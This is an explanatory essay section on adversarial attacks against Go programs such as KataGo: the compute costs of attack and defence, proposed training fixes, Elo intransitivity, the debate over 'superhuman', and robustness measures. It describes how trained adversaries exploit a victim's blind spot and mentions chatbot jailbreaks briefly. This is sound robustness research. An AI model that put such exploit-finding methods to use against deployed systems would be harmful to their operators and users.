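Over nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days and training the victims took 282, a ratio of about 18 to 1. The ratio would still be about 13 to 1 without the ninth adversary, which no victim trained against, and without about 420 GPU-days in the fourth round that the team later thought had been unnecessary.

Most of the difference in compute comes from how much the adversary has to learn. The adversaries needed 3,587 million training steps, 14 times the victims' 256 million, while each step took only about 1.3 times as much compute. To block a known attack, the victim has to correct one misjudgement, and its training includes examples of it from the first game. An adversary has to find a position that the new victim misjudges, then learn to steer a whole game towards it.

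This makes defence appear to take fewer resources than attack, but a defender who wants protection against unknown attacks must also spend resources finding them, while an attacker needs only one that works. Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage, and their results support this at around 512 visits. At 4,096 visits and above, the conclusion depends on the ninth adversary, which had gained experience from eight rounds of the defender's own training.

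*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* suggests looking for ways to generate attacks with less computation. In latent adversarial training, for example, the trainer disturbs a network's internal activations and teaches it to behave well anyway, without having to find a real game that causes the failure. This might allow hundreds of rounds with the computation now needed for nine, but it could also waste training on activations that no Go position would produce.

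### Automatic practice on misjudged positions

KataGo's seeded positions depend on people noticing a mistake. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, automate a related idea by restarting self-play from positions the program has misjudged. They rank positions by regret, the average squared difference between the program's evaluations and the final result over the rest of the game:

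$$
R(s_t) = \frac{1}{T-t} \sum_{i=t}^{T} \bigl(V(s_i) - z\bigr)^2
$$

Here *s_t* is the position at move *t*, *T* is the end of the game, *V* is the search's value for the chosen move and *z* is the result. The program keeps a stock of high-regret positions and trains most often on those with the highest regret.

In 9×9 Go, 40 more rounds of this training raised a strong program's win rate against KataGo from 69.3% to 78.2%, while ordinary AlphaZero training brought no improvement. This shows that targeted practice can help a program that has stopped improving. However, the board is too small to test resistance to the cyclic attack, which has worked only on boards of 11×11 and larger.

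The method would also have trouble finding rings from self-play alone. Suppose a program estimates a 99% chance of winning with a doomed ring on the board. If its opponent captures the ring and the program loses, the squared error is 0.99², or about 0.98. In self-play, the opponent has the same blind spot and usually leaves the ring alone, so the program wins and the error is 0.01², or 0.0001. If some of the games came from an adversary, the method could use regret to identify the critical positions without an expert.

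### Training against a population

Tseng and colleagues also propose training methods that might discover attacks like this one during ordinary learning. One is policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which trains each new player to beat a weighted mixture of the existing players, adds it to the population, and recalculates the weights. A player that wins by trapping rings would stay in the population, so later players could train against it and learn the defence. But some player still has to find the trap first, and the nine-round experiment suggests that this step takes the most compute.

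The other is R-NaD, the method behind DeepNash, a program that plays the hidden-information board game Stratego. R-NaD penalises a player for playing too differently from a reference version of itself, and updates the reference from time to time. This is meant to stop training from cycling, with each new strategy beating the last until an old one works again.

Nobody appears to have published a test of either method against a cyclic attacker in Go. Recent results from other games are mixed:

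- *Street Fighter.* *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports training a fresh attacker against a frozen PSRO player. The attacker won 97% of the time from the left side of the screen and 88% from the right. Against players trained by a simpler method, in which each side learns independently, it won 96% and 91%. The differences are within the margins of error.
- *Small hidden-information games.* *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) compares methods in four games small enough to calculate exactly how badly a player can lose to a perfect opponent. Over more than 5,600 training runs, PSRO, R-NaD and similar methods did no better than simpler general-purpose training. A later version with five games and 7,000 runs reached the same result.
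- *The Coin Game.* *GARIP* (2026) reports better results for R-NaD in this simple two-player game. A freshly trained attacker scored −11.07 on average against it, compared with +7.83 against a method whose reference never moves. Methods of this kind helped only where plain self-play went round in circles. In a game where it didn't, plain self-play was the hardest to exploit.

These games differ too much from Go to settle the question, but they give little reason to expect an easy fix. The Street Fighter experiment is the most discouraging, because it used much the same test as the Go experiments and the attacker nearly always won. The Coin Game result suggests that R-NaD would help if KataGo's self-play kept cycling between strategies, but KataGo's trouble with rings looks more like a stable weakness that no opponent in self-play ever exploits.

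### Learning while under attack

In all these experiments the victim stays frozen while the attacker trains, often for hundreds of thousands of games. Tseng and colleagues suggest letting the victim update as the attack develops. In the nine rounds, learning to resist a new adversary took between 8 and 85 GPU-days, or about half a day to six days on eight A6000 cards. This gives a rough idea of how quickly a victim could respond.

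That would be fast enough to stop an attacker from using the same trap for months. It would do less against someone who prepared privately on a downloaded copy and needed to win only one game. A real defender would have only the records of its lost games, whereas the victims in the experiment could play the adversary as often as they liked. The obvious substitute is to start self-play from positions in those records, as KataGo already does. But no published experiment in Go seems to have measured how well a victim that keeps learning defends against an attacker that also keeps learning.

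## Is a program that loses this way still superhuman?

The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, but amateurs beat the adversary. KataGo is superhuman against opponents who simply play good Go, but not against everyone, since a strong amateur who knows the cyclic attack has beaten it.

### How weak the adversary is

The first paper reports that Tony Wang, a Go novice and one of its lead authors, beat the finished adversary by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 points as White. The adversary's rank of about 17 kyu on KGS is stronger evidence that it is a weak player, because the rank comes from more than 2,300 games against the public.

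In all these games the adversary was still predicting KataGo's replies, so it might have done better with an accurate model of its human opponents. The researchers doubt that it would have won many more games, since it does poorly even against some other KataGo networks. That seems right, because the trap works only if the opponent ignores a threatened ring, and better predictions would not make people do that.

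### Why no Elo rating fits

Elo ratings assume that strength is transitive. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give the exact condition for the ratings to fit. If *p(i, j)* is the probability that player *i* beats player *j*, every three players must satisfy

$$
\log\frac{p(i,j)}{p(j,i)} + \log\frac{p(j,k)}{p(k,j)} + \log\frac{p(k,i)}{p(i,k)} = 0
$$

Here *i* is the adversary, *j* is KataGo and *k* is an amateur. The adversary is favoured to beat KataGo, KataGo to beat the amateur, and the amateur to beat the adversary, so all three logarithms are positive and their sum cannot be zero.

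Two estimates of the adversary's rating differ by almost 4,000 points. Winning 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits would put it 623 points above KataGo, at about 5,750. But at 17 kyu, it is weaker than GnuGo, an old program that plays at 10 or 11 kyu. Wang and colleagues cite figures that put the former champion Lee Sedol 2,068 points above GnuGo, which would put the adversary below 1,800. Its actual rating would depend on whom it played, and it would rank first on a server full of KataGo copies.

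Smaller cycles had appeared among Go programs before. Balduzzi and colleagues describe one between an older program called Zen and two variants of AlphaGo, one using its value network and the other its policy network. The value variant beat the policy variant in 70% of games, the policy variant beat Zen in essentially all of them, and Zen beat the value variant in 60%. Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Giving each program two extra numbers to describe which opponents it tends to beat corrected both. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) points out, for a similar method, that such scores no longer translate easily into a ranking.

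### Do cycles disappear among strong players?

It was reasonable to expect that a program as strong as KataGo would not be part of a cycle like this. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue that games like Go have the shape of a spinning top, where height represents strength and width represents the amount of cycling at each level. The shape is widest among mediocre strategies and narrows towards perfect play.

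"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that the wide part of the top exists in Go by constructing a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. Two programs begin by filling separate halves of the board, and each identifies the other's strategy from the order of its moves. Each program has 180 points to fill, enough to send about 1,000 bits. They then look up in a shared table which of them is supposed to win, and the other resigns. The table can contain any pattern of wins, including a cycle through all the strategies. These strategies are very weak, and nobody would play like this.

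The evidence for the narrow part comes from experiments. The researchers sampled roughly a thousand search programs for each game, including some programmed to lose, and used 3×3 and 4×4 boards for Go. Cycling was greatest among programs of middling strength. Later studies found the same shape in human games of chess (*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, 2021) and Xiangqi, or Chinese chess (*JiangJun*, 2023).

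Wang and colleagues present their result as evidence against this picture. It does rule out the simplest version, in which strategies fall into layers and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. Players who beat each other in a cycle must share a layer, so the novice, the adversary and KataGo would all be in one layer, along with every professional in between.

Czarnecki and colleagues don't claim that real games are this tidy. They also use a looser method, which finds the mixture of players that no opponent can beat on average, puts those players in the top group, and repeats the process with the rest. In a pool of the adversary, KataGo, a professional and a novice, the first three beat one another in a circle and would form the top group. The looser version still holds, but only if the adversary, a 17-kyu program, ranks alongside KataGo.

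The data supporting the spinning-top hypothesis could not have revealed this weakness, because the boards were too small for the cyclic attack and neither the sampled programs nor the human players had trained for millions of moves against one frozen opponent. Czarnecki and colleagues themselves warn that training can produce very weak strategies that beat a chosen target. KataGo may also be much further from perfect play than its lead over humans suggests, so cycles could still become rarer at higher levels of skill. The attack is therefore strong evidence against assuming that a superhuman program is safe from cycles, but only weak evidence against the hypothesis itself.

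### The argument over the word

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that the best Go programs are not superhuman because strong humans can beat them. The post was originally titled *Go has been un-solved*. Its author changed the title, but not the argument, after readers objected that a game is solved only when its result under perfect play is known, which has never been true of full-size Go.

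One commenter replied that the computer deserved the credit, because a program had found the strategy with a large amount of computing and a human had merely carried it out. The author answered that someone preparing to play Magnus Carlsen would study his games with a computer and use any refutation it found, and nobody would say the computer had beaten Carlsen. The author argued that "it's the match score that matters most", regardless of where the knowledge came from.

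The commenter then raised a harder case, in which the challenger had a perfect simulator of Carlsen and could query it millions of times. The commenter called it "pretty borderline" whether that challenger would really have beaten Carlsen. The author replied that a person cannot memorise millions of lines, so they have to compress whatever the computer finds into ideas they understand and can apply at the board. This describes Pelrine's wins well, since no two of his games were the same.

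The author accepted that if two odd opening moves gave Carlsen a stroke and he started playing at random, winning that way would not count as beating him. But the author also doubted that Carlsen has any weakness that a generally weak player could exploit, which is the strongest point on the author's side. KataGo loses to a program that novices beat, and no top professional is known to have such a flaw. The comparison isn't quite fair, because nobody can make a fixed copy of a professional and train against it for a million games.

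The same commenter also suggested that only KataGo had the flaw, but withdrew this after Tony Wang listed the evidence from other programs. Wang and colleagues still call KataGo superhuman. They see the attack as exposing a gap between average-case performance, how well a system does in typical conditions, and worst-case performance, how badly it can fail when someone looks for a weakness. David Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, another lead author, said the team had begun to write "typically superhuman".

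"Superhuman" has normally described results against people trying to play well, which is a reason to keep the word. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* dates superhuman play to AlphaGo's win over the top-ranked player in May 2017. By that standard KataGo still qualifies, and even Shin Jin-seo needed a two-stone handicap in 2026. Wu's wording is better than a plain yes or no because readers can predict both results from it. A professional who plays good Go against KataGo will nearly always lose, and one who had learned the attack in early 2023 could expect to win. The post's title is harder to defend for the current networks, since nobody has published human wins against them with the attack.

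### Could a human have avoided the blunder?

"Worst case" is still vague, so Tseng and colleagues define three measures of robustness. The first, human robustness, involves a hypothetical observer who knows everything and can hand some of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program is human-robust if the observer can find no point at which that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do much better than the program.

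The observer chooses the moment because the person could not be expected to know when the program is about to fail. The improvement has to be consistent because anyone can guess right once, and intentional because beginners sometimes play a good move for a bad reason. For example, some rush to capture stones that are already dead, which happens to stop an attacker from using those stones later.

In the atari adversary's published game, the victim made the fatal move of filling the ring's last liberty, where a club player would have captured one of the many stones in atari. The victim therefore fails the test despite nine rounds of training to resist attacks, and so does every other program the team examined, including KataGo's official networks.

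This verdict rests on expert judgement. A player asked to take over at a particular move can also guess that something is wrong there. A fair experiment would mix the critical positions with ordinary ones and ask club players for a move in each. The critical positions are so simple that the verdict would probably be the same.

### How much computing does an attacker need?

The second measure is the training-compute robustness discussed earlier. For a program *π* and a target win rate *w*, the definition is

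$$
R_w(\pi) = \min\{\, C(a) : W(a,\pi) \ge w,\; I(a) \le I(\pi) \,\}
$$

where *C(a)* is the computing used to train attacker *a*, *W(a, π)* is its win rate against *π*, and *I* is the computing each side uses per move.

The hardened victim at 4,096 visits shows how experiments lower the upper limit when *w* is one half:

| Opponent | Its win rate | Training cost as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|
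| Copy of the victim | 50% | 100% |
| June 2022 network | 66% | 77% |
| Ninth adversary | 59% | 26% |

The June 2022 network lowers the limit only because it is slightly better at ordinary Go, but the ninth adversary lowers it much further by exploiting a fault. Among KataGo's official releases, the limit is about 10% for the June 2022 network and 9% for the May 2024 one, so both score poorly.

The measure depends on what the attacker is allowed to do. An attacker who can read the weights can copy the program without effort and win half the games, which makes the score zero. KataGo's weights are public, so only the gray-box rule prevents this. Raising the target to 90% of games avoids the problem, because a copy won't win that many. The original adversary meets that target against the June 2022 network at 4,096 visits, but no published attacker meets it against the May 2024 network at the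 same number of visits.

### How fast does extra search repair the fault?

The third measure, inference-compute robustness, is how quickly a program's results improve with extra search, judged by the fixed-copy comparison described earlier. To count as robust, the program has to improve quickly even against the attacker where extra search helps least.

The hardened victim does very well on this measure against the atari adversary, whose win rate falls from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096. Its odds of winning fall about 100-fold over three doublings, or by a factor of

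$$
\left(\frac{0.81/0.19}{0.04/0.96}\right)^{1/3} \approx 4.7
$$

per doubling. An ordinary opponent's odds fall by about 2.3. Search therefore repairs this fault faster than it improves ordinary play, even though the same attack shows that the victim is not human-robust and is cheap to beat at 512 visits.

Against the ninth adversary, each doubling of the victim's search divides the adversary's odds of winning by only 1.19, so the victim's overall score is poor. KataGo's official networks also do badly against their strongest attackers. A developer who had tested only the atari adversary would have concluded that more search would fix the weakness.

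### From Go to other AI systems

Both papers draw conclusions about AI in general. The modest conclusion is that great ability does not guarantee robustness. KataGo establishes this, since one clear counterexample is enough.

Tseng and colleagues draw the bolder conclusion that other systems will be harder to protect. They argue that Go ought to be an easy case because its programs are far better than humans on average, an attacker can make only legal moves, and the game is adversarial by nature, so being hard to exploit does not conflict with playing well. If defences fail in Go, they should also fail in messier settings. Gleave made the same argument to Scientific American about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to break its own rules.

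This follows only if Go is easier in every respect that matters, and in some respects it is harder:

- *One mistake can be fatal.* Losing a single ring usually loses the game, and KataGo cannot decline to move or ask a person to check. Other systems can sometimes do both.
- *The victim stood still.* The attacker had unlimited games against a frozen program. A company running an online service can limit queries, watch for attacks and update its model.
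- *Self-play may be part of the cause.* Tseng and colleagues suspect it. If they are right, the result applies most directly to programs that learn by playing themselves, and less directly to models trained on human writing.

The contrast in average ability between Go programs and language models was also easier to draw in 2024, when Tseng and colleagues could describe language models as struggling to surpass humans. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and suggest attacking strong programs in other games and settings.

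The bolder conclusion may still be true. Image classifiers and language models have well-documented adversarial failures of their own, which are better evidence about those systems than the Go results are. The Go results add a reason to doubt that such failures will disappear once a system is good enough at its task.
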